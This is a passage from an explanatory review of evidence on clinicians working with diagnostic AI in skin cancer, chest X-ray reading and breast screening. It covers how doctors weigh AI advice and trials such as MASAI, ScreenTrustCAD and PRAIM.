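Many later papers reported that AI helped clinicians. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten of them, published up to November 2022.

| Clinicians | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
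| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

The groups appear in different sets of studies, so the first row is not an average of the others. Both measures rose in every group, so the clinicians did more than become more willing to call a lesion malignant. Clinicians without dermatology training who used AI scored about the same as dermatologists working without AI, which could matter a great deal for family doctors far from a specialist.

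These results all show augmentation. The pooled analysis has no AI-alone arm, so it cannot test for complementarity. Krakowski and colleagues cite the 2020 experiment as showing that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone, but that result comes from the simulated groups.

The size of the improvement from AI help is also in some doubt. In nine of the twelve studies in the wider review, the same person judged the same case first without AI and then with it. A second look can improve a diagnosis by itself, so separating the two effects requires a control group that looks twice without AI. Eight of the twelve were experiments rather than clinical studies.

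### Tests in the clinic

Reader studies use images that somebody has already selected and cleaned up, whereas prospective studies enrol patients first and then test the AI on whatever lesions they have. Menzies, Sinz and colleagues (2023) ran a prospective study, *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, at two specialist centres in Australia and Austria. It tested two AI systems that ran on a phone with a simple lens attachment.

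On 172 suspicious lesions, 84 of them malignant, the newer system was 1.2 points more accurate than specialists, well within the margin of error, and 21.5 points more accurate than novices. The older system had done better than clinicians in experiments, but in the clinic it was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists. Comparisons on stored images can therefore be wrong about whether AI or doctors will do better in the clinic, and presumably the same is true of comparisons between AI and human-AI teams.

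The trial also tested decisions about whether to dismiss, biopsy or monitor 5,696 lesions from 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 of these lesions were malignant. The newer system chose correctly about half a percentage point less often than specialists, a difference of about 28 lesions. Small differences in accuracy can matter here, because a rule that dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time and missed all 18 cancers. In MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI*, Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, said that the AI tends to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would. Menzies and colleagues compared doctors with AI, so their trial shows where specialists were still ahead but not whether doctors and AI would do better together.

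Very few prospective studies have tested that. Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, searched the literature to January 2026 and included ten studies in their main analysis. These gave ten sets of results for dermoscopy without AI, six for AI alone and one for doctors assisted by AI. The AI systems' sensitivity ranged from 16% to 97%, so an average for AI alone would mean little.

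The one result for dermatologists assisted by AI came from a German study of 228 moles and melanomas by Winkler and colleagues. Dermatologists who used a neural network caught all 38 malignant lesions and correctly cleared 83.7% of the benign ones. Missing none of 38 is encouraging but compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. Diao and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right. Another review, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026), found eleven eligible studies. Eight compared dermatologists directly with AI, and one that tested dermatologists with AI support reported neither sensitivity nor specificity.

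### Newer models against experts

Newer models have superseded the networks of 2019 and 2020. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) introduced one of them, a foundation model called PanDerm. A foundation model is a large network that learns from broad data before anyone adapts it to a task. The paper's reader study used the same 1,511 images as the 2020 experiment, so a test on other cases is more informative.

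Anriot and colleagues published a study comparing physicians with AI in skin cancer diagnosis in 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians took part between March 2023 and August 2025, and the researchers drew on 1,117 standardised clinical cases. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports that physicians with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy made the right diagnosis 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm when it used only the images and 56.7% for a first-generation network. The experts led PanDerm by only two points, and PanDerm, the newer model, led the older network by more than 15.

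AI did better than the clinicians when the only question was whether a lesion was malignant, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Its specificity was 94% to 97%, which implies it caught only about 67% to 70% of the malignant lesions. The clinicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Many patients would prefer the clinicians' errors to the AI's, because a missed melanoma can kill.

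This is a weaker argument for keeping a doctor in charge than it looks, because an AI can be made more cautious by lowering its cut-off for calling a lesion malignant. The readers in the 2020 experiment showed the same caution when they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, behaving as if the threshold were a malignancy probability below 25%. Tschandl and colleagues gave the network a cut-off of 17% for a later test. To show that doctors add something beyond caution, researchers would have to compare them with an AI adjusted to the same sensitivity, as Hekler and colleagues did.

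These results suggest that novice clinicians gain the most from AI, but they are also the ones the AI alone beats most easily. Experts are close enough to the AI in accuracy for a team to have a realistic chance of beating it, but in 2020 they gained little from its advice unless they were already unsure.

### What a photograph leaves out

A dermatologist in a clinic can feel whether a lesion is firm or raised, ask how long it has been there and compare it with the patient's other moles. In CME30's *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans*, Philipp Tschandl noted that the computer analyses only an "optical snapshot", while doctors usually examine the whole patient and consider age and risk. Most reader studies withhold some or all of this information from the doctors too, so their results may understate what a person could add.

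The value of the extra information that doctors get in person is unclear. As part of the 2020 work, eleven doctors reconsidered lesions that they had earlier diagnosed face to face, this time using images, the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location and the network's probabilities. Nobody told them that they had treated the patients before. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. The network's advice seems to have helped these doctors more than having the patient in the room, although the sample was small (79 lesions) and included only lesions that somebody had thought worth removing. Some of the information missing from an image, such as age, location and medical history, is also easy to type into an AI, but what a doctor learns by touch is harder to supply.

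Unfamiliar lesions are a more serious weakness. The 2020 network could choose only among seven diagnoses and could not answer "none of these". Tschandl and colleagues tested it on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, which included unpigmented cancers, lesions on mucous membranes and poor-quality pictures. It gave the right specific diagnosis for 53.9% of these unfamiliar images, against 76.2% for images of the kind it was trained on. A doctor who recognises that a lesion is unlike those in the training data could usefully override the network. Standard test sets give little chance to observe such overrides, because they consist mainly of the listed diagnoses and, in this case, left out lesions with ambiguous pathology.

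There is too little evidence to say how well either the AI or the team performs on darker skin. Menzies and colleagues enrolled only people with the three lightest of the six standard skin types. Krakowski and colleagues found that darker skin was underrepresented in the data behind the studies they pooled, and Diao and colleagues warn that retrospective tests often overestimate how accurate an algorithm will be for patients with diverse skin tones.

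Clinical use has gone ahead anyway. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) describes the first three months of an AI service at one NHS trust, from November 2024. Of the 1,230 lesions it assessed, the records list 20 as belonging to Asian or African patients. The service routed 711 lesions to an in-person appointment with a dermatologist after the AI had suggested a diagnosis. A separate dermatologist reviewed the AI's assessment of the other 519, and 274 of those ended in discharge without an in-person appointment. On these figures, the service discharged no patients on the AI's assessment alone.

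## Chest X-rays: radiologists given AI predictions

In the skin cancer experiments, doctors usually saw a photograph and little else. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray at work normally also has information about the patient, such as the treating doctor's reason for ordering the image, temperature and pulse, and blood test results. A cloudy patch on the image could be pus, blood or some other fluid. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough. A program that reads only the image cannot take the cough into account, so chest X-rays are a good way to test whether humans can improve on AI by using extra information.

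### The experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023), tested whether radiologists could combine their own knowledge with an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and used 324 past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input is the image, and its output is a probability for each finding on a list of possible findings.

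The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. This avoids a weakness of most of the skin cancer studies, in which the AI's help came with a second look at the same case. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how a prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

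Most of these findings have no definitive test. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged, for example. So five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, set the reference answers. They read all 324 cases with the patients' histories and estimated the probability of each finding, which counted as present if their average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, so a correct AI prediction would not count as accurate if the panel had missed the finding.

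### What the predictions and the history changed

The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The researchers ranked the AI and the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula combining its probability with a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of them, so the radiologists' assessments could add a little to the AI's.

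Seeing the AI's predictions did not measurably improve the radiologists' average accuracy. With the X-ray alone, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the reference answer (scored as 0 or 1) was 0.226. The predictions widened it by 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.008 either way, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Radiologists who saw the predictions gave probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history narrowed the gap by 0.009, or 4%.

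The average effect was near zero because the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. They helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that a finding was absent. Since average accuracy barely changed, most of these radiologists were presumably still less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone.

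The results depend more on the choice of reference answer than the paper's phrase "qualitatively robust" suggests. In the last two columns below, a negative number means radiologists moved closer to the reference, and each estimate has a margin of about 0.008.

| Reference answer | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Effect of AI predictions | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, finding present above 50% | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
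| Expert panel, finding present above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Expert panel, clear-cut cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The last two rows are biased against the AI's advice, because a radiologist who follows the AI tends to agree less with colleagues who never saw it. They also raise doubt about how much the patient's history helps, since it helped only when the radiologists who set the reference had read it too. Knowing about a cough probably does improve a diagnosis, but some of the measured benefit may come from the same notes influencing both groups of radiologists in the same way.

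None of these versions shows a clear benefit from the AI's predictions. The most favourable analysis compared radiologists with the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, and found an improvement of about 3%, of borderline statistical significance.

### Two errors in weighing the advice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by comparing the radiologists' judgments with Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability. Under this rule, a radiologist estimates the odds that the finding is present from what they have already seen, then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the finding is present than if it is absent.

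The first error is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is eight times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent (a likelihood ratio of 8), and its evidence is independent of the radiologist's. The odds should become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. The researchers estimate that radiologists behave as if they raised the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.26. That would reduce the ratio from 8 to about 1.7, so this radiologist would move only from 20% to 30%.

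The second error is to treat the AI's evidence as separate from the radiologist's own when it isn't. Suppose that one patient in five has a finding, and that a certain shadow is four times as likely in patients who have it. Seeing the shadow should raise a radiologist's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. If the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts the shadow again would go to 80%. One who also gives the AI's prediction too little weight, as in the first error, would reach only 59%, which is still too high.

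Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, the radiologist puts the probability at 60% after studying the image, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the base rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent would raise the estimate to 78%, or to 65% with the low weight. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same image. If, among the patients this radiologist puts at 60%, an AI prediction of 30% is half as common when the finding is present as when it is absent, the estimate should fall to 43%.

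The researchers put both errors into one equation:

log(odds after the advice) = d × log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio allows for what the reasoner has already seen. The version of the model that best fits the radiologists has b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and a likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The paper calls the low weight b "automation neglect" and the double counting of shared information "signal dependence neglect".

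The evidence for the second error is that these radiologists got worse when the AI was unsure. Underweighting the AI's predictions cannot explain this on its own. Someone who underweights good advice, but is otherwise rational, moves part of the way towards the right answer. If that is enough to change their decision, moving the whole way would have changed it too, so they gain less than they could but the advice never makes their decisions worse. The radiologists also raised their probabilities on average when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where Bayes' rule implies that they should have lowered them.

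The pattern also holds across cases. In about 25% of the readings, treating the AI as independent should have moved the radiologist the right way without overshooting, and the gap to the reference fell by 0.095. In 22.5%, it should have moved them the wrong way, and the gap rose by 0.042. In the rest, the theory is consistent with the gap rising or falling, and it rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of readings, these changes average close to zero, which matches the average effect.

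The evidence for the first error is less secure. People use probability sliders differently, so one radiologist's 70% may be as reliable as another's 90%. When the researchers adjusted for this by converting each unaided report to the rate at which such reports proved right, the estimated weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own evidence. On those figures, radiologists underreact to both and favour their own evidence only slightly. Double counting still fitted the data better than the alternatives. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

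Radiologists lowered their probability estimates, and their assessments improved, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This is evidence against the rival explanation that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise a probability on the AI's advice but never to lower it.

### Why few cases should go to both

The researchers then asked whether to leave each case to the AI, a radiologist without the AI, or a radiologist who sees its prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10, close to what they had paid, and treated the AI's as free. They estimated from the treatment recommendations that the typical radiologist regards a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. A rule then assigned each case using only the AI's probability.

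When the AI is confident that airspace opacity is absent, radiologists do better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone does better still. Radiologists don't work any faster with the prediction, so involving one in these cases costs money and adds errors. When the AI is unsure, radiologists outperform it, and they do best without seeing its prediction. Few cases are therefore best judged by the two together.

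If missing a finding costs less than $100, the rule assigns almost all cases to the AI. As that cost rises, it assigns more cases to radiologists, up to 51%, and they decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists were perfect Bayesians, the rule would increasingly give them the prediction along with the case as the cost rose above $100. The recommendation to have radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on how people currently use advice, which training could in principle change.

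Under this form of routing, the AI decides about half the cases with nobody checking, even when a missed finding would be extremely harmful. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued for such a division. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that he and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote an editorial calling for a clear separation of roles. Breast screening programmes have tested similar divisions on real patients.

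However, the rule handles one finding at a time, while a real chest X-ray report covers many. If the AI's prediction is certain for the lungs but uncertain for the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, so the rule saves much less work. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they received only the difficult ones.

The AI's lead also varied by finding, and it was ahead on most but not all of them. It beat 89% of the radiologists on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), 68% or 69% on airspace opacity, consolidation and an enlarged heart, and 54% on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It beat fewer than half of them on fluid in the lungs (42%), pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung (43%), and fractures (49%). Some of these findings were rare, so the exact ranks are uncertain. CheXpert dates from 2019, so its results are a poor guide to which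 gaps remain for current systems.

### Who benefited

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions on the two main findings. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that predict who benefits, using data from 140 participants in the same experiment. Neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much they gained.

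That is surprising, since weaker readers have more errors to fix and novices gained the most from AI in the skin cancer studies. Part of the difference between the studies may be statistical. A reader who does badly by chance in one batch of cases will tend to do better in the next, with or without AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the gains of the weakest readers. Yu and colleagues reduced this exaggeration by using a method that pulls extreme scores towards the group average.

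The two errors suggest another reason. How much a radiologist gains from the AI depends on how they combine its prediction with their own view, and years of reading X-rays without an AI give little practice at that. A weak reader has more to gain from good advice but may be no better at recognising it. An expert may know the images very well and still treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it is based on the same shadow they have already considered.

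Using data from the same experiment, Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI. This fits the override condition, because a person who knows when they are likely to be wrong can defer to the AI in those cases. But the finding comes from the same group of radiologists, so it needs to be tested on others before a hospital could use it to decide who gets AI help.

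### Whether explanations help

The radiologists in this experiment saw only probabilities. A language model can also give reasons, which might help a doctor see what its answer is based on. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked unaided. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

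| Format | GPT-4 alone | Gain over unaided radiologists (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly helped. Spitzer and colleagues say it let physicians spot the model's errors, but the last column supports that only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw just a diagnosis rejected wrong answers about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were somewhat more willing to accept right answers, and the model's answers were also right slightly more often in that format. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format, the reasoning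 made no significant difference. The step-by-step group also had only 23 radiologists, and the model got four of their 20 cases wrong.

This is augmentation without complementarity, since GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The figures for the step-by-step group suggest why. These radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of its right ones. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, they would have comfortably beaten the model's 80% accuracy. Because they scored below 80%, they can have corrected at most about 37% of its errors. The diagnoses were open-ended, so radiologists who rejected a wrong one still had to find the right one, and they must often have chosen another wrong one instead.

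GPT-4 is now an old model. These cases also come from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers checked whether it had memorised them and found no sign that it had, but it may have seen some in training, which would inflate its score.

### From paid reading to hospital work

Agarwal and colleagues have fairly good evidence that their radiologists were not careless, even though they were reading old cases, where mistakes harmed no patients, for a per-case fee that rewarded speed. Reading images remotely for pay is ordinary work for these radiologists, and US hospitals routinely buy it. The participants disagreed with the expert panel in 19.4% of judgments, the same rate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays for real patients, with a margin of error of about three percentage points on the difference. Offering some participants a $120 bonus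 for accuracy made no detectable difference.

These checks concern how well the radiologists read X-rays, mostly without AI, so they don't show that radiologists in a hospital would use an AI the way the participants did. The participants saw 50 example predictions beforehand and got no feedback as they worked, whereas a radiologist who uses the same system every day for a year has far more chance to learn when it fails. In a final survey, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain the low weight they gave it.

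*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists read more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%, though some radiologists still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. The number of scans rose by 16%, while reading speed and patient mortality did not change.

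The fall from 30% to 12% suggests that radiologists in the experiment may have been reluctant partly because they were unfamiliar with the AI. Radiologists may have learned to give good advice its proper weight, or they may have stopped checking the advice. Agreement rates cannot show which happened, and mortality is too blunt a measure to reveal a modest change in accuracy.

Follow-up scans give some evidence on whether the radiologists were right to override the AI. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist agreed in 54% of those second scans that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, and therefore harmful overrides, but others may have been right, with treatment dissolving the clot before the second scan.

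## Breast screening: dividing the reading between AI and radiologists

The chest X-ray experiment suggested giving some cases to the AI and others to radiologists, but the researchers calculated this from past readings and did not try it on patients. Breast screening programmes have tried dividing the work in studies of tens or hundreds of thousands of women, with biopsy-confirmed cancers as the outcome. Screening suits this division because each round detects cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, and many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). A programme can give one of those readings to an AI, or use the AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram.

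### Double reading and recall

In double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram. At the Stockholm hospital that ran the first study below, if either one sees something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also doubles the radiologists' reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

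Because of that shortage, most trials test whether a programme can use AI to reduce the number of readings without missing more cancers. They therefore compare radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. This design can show augmentation, but showing complementarity would also require a comparison with AI alone.

### ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD came closest to making that comparison. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the study, which covered 55,581 women screened at the Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI from Lunit independently read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, it went to a consensus meeting. Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out which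 women each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting, and what happened to those women afterwards.

| First readers | Sent to the meeting | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

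One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls. The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference well within the margin of error, and led to 47% fewer recalls.

"AI alone" describes only the initial reading here, because radiologists still ran the consensus meeting. They dismissed 2,301 of the 3,162 cases that the AI flagged. Recalling every flagged woman would have raised the recall rate from 1.5% to 5.7% of those screened. The low recall rate therefore depended on both the AI and the radiologists. The meeting considered only flagged cases, however, so it could not catch cancers that the AI had missed.

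The people at the meeting also had more information than they would in a programme where only the AI read first. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers credited to the AI, and they could take those flags into account. They recalled 4.6% of the women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged (87 of 1,898), compared with 15.5% of those whose mammograms only the second radiologist had flagged (160 of 1,030). Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's suspicion alone had cancer, compared with 5% of those recalled on the second radiologist's alone.

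Dembrower and colleagues suspect that people at the meeting were more inclined to dismiss cases flagged by the AI because they knew two colleagues had found nothing. Researchers who did a later analysis, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, agree that this behaviour may hide some of the AI's benefit. Some of the women whose cases were dismissed may have had cancers that nobody confirmed at the time. This is the same underreliance seen in the radiologists who read knee scans, but here rejecting a warning can mean missing a cancer.

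### What the radiologist added to the AI

The table also shows that one radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, an increase of 6%. They also caused 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Ordinary double reading led to between five and six such recalls for each cancer found.

A programme might accept the extra unnecessary recalls, since they are usually far less serious than a missed cancer. But the extra cancers found are weak evidence of human skill, because when any one reader's suspicion is enough to trigger a meeting, adding a reader can only increase the number of cancers found. Lowering the AI's cut-off could also increase that number, and Hekler and colleagues tested this alternative for skin cancer. The equivalent test here would set the cut-off so that the AI alone sent 4,972 women to the meeting, but the researchers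 used only one cut-off, fixed in advance.

Studies of stored mammograms compare the AI's own answers with those of radiologists, before any meeting, and their results conflict. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers that emerged over the next 39 months, and the first radiologist caught 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

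An Australian cohort study, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, had a much less favourable result. Its AI caught about as many cancers as the radiologists but correctly cleared only 81% of healthy women, while the radiologists cleared 97%. A simulated programme that replaced one radiologist with this AI found 6.37 cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than the 6.97 found by the existing programme. Radiologists clearly improve on an AI like this one, but it is much less certain whether they improve on the best current systems.

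### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. Because the assignment was random, the trial is the strongest evidence that introducing AI can improve a screening programme.

The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This is a limited form of routing, because the AI's score determined only whether a mammogram was read by one radiologist or two.

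In 2023, Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Nearly all of this reduction follows from the design, since using one reader instead of two for nine mammograms in ten removes 45% of the readings. The percentage of time saved could differ, because the trial measured the number of readings, not how long they took.

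By the end of the trial, radiologists had found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. That is 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0, an increase of 29%. The false alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the control group.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so a reduction would suggest that screening was catching tumours that matter. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error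 runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI method no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly passed.

MASAI changed several things at once. The radiologists in the AI group had a score, marks on the image and an instruction about the riskiest cases, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. The trial shows that this combination found more cancers than double reading, with about half the readings, but it doesn't separate the effects of each change. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists who read the nine-tenths of mammograms with lower scores improved on the AI's judgments or just confirmed them.

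### Routing by confidence

Two research groups designed rules that would accept the AI's confident answers and send the other mammograms to radiologists. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) set two cut-offs on the AI's score. The AI clears mammograms that score below the lower cut-off and marks those above the upper one as suspicious. A radiologist decides the ones in between.

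The researchers set the cut-offs using past mammograms with known outcomes. To let the AI miss no more than 3% of cancers, for example, they would find the score that 97% of mammograms with cancer exceeded and have the AI clear only mammograms below it. They would set the upper cut-off so that very few mammograms from healthy women scored above it. Moving the two cut-offs further apart makes the AI's decisions safer but leaves more mammograms for radiologists to read.

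On German screening data from sites that had not contributed to the AI's training, the results were as follows.

| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI for its confident 63%, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Dividing the reading led to fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms than either the AI or the radiologist alone, so it was complementarity and not just a trade between the two kinds of error. It worked even though the AI was worse than the radiologist overall, because the AI was better on the cases it was confident about. The test was biased in the radiologists' favour because it used cancers that screening had detected. At least one radiologist had already flagged each of them, so the AI could get no credit for finding a cancer that everyone had missed. On the other hand, the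 study compared this arrangement with a single radiologist, and German programmes use two.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use the AI's reading of a mammogram or hand it to radiologists. Handing over a mammogram because the AI is unsure gains nothing if radiologists also find it hard. CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. It sends a new mammogram to radiologists if they were right more often than the AI on past mammograms with similar scores, and otherwise leaves the decision to the AI. CoDoC doesn't need access to the images, so a hospital could fit it to an AI bought from another supplier.

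In a simulation on UK data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading for the same number of missed cancers, and it cut radiologists' work by 66%. The researchers report that it also beat the AI alone. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% compared with both clinicians and AI alone, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems they tried. CoDoC learns from data on both the clinicians and the AI, so the theorem of Peng and colleagues does not rule out its success.

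Both designs depend on a given score continuing to mean the same thing. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 NHS sites for a trial run that did not affect patients, the pattern of scores shifted and they had to reset the threshold. ScreenTrustCAD had a milder version of the problem. The researchers chose a cut-off that should have produced a 2% rise in cancers found, but the rise was larger. That error was welcome, but the same drift at a lower cut-off could mean that an AI clears more women with cancer than intended.

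### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study used everyday screening to test a product based on the ideas of Leibig and colleagues. The important difference was that radiologists still read the mammograms the AI labelled as normal. If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software showed a warning with a prompt to look again.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI. After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar.

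PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to open each mammogram in the AI software, and their choices may have depended on things that also affect the chance of finding cancer. A radiologist might avoid unfamiliar software for a complicated case, or use it more on days with time to spare. The researchers adjusted for who read each mammogram and for the AI's own prediction, which removes some of the bias, but they couldn't adjust for reasons that nobody recorded. MASAI, which was randomised, found a larger increase in cancer detection, so PRAIM's increase is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, although its exact size is less certain.

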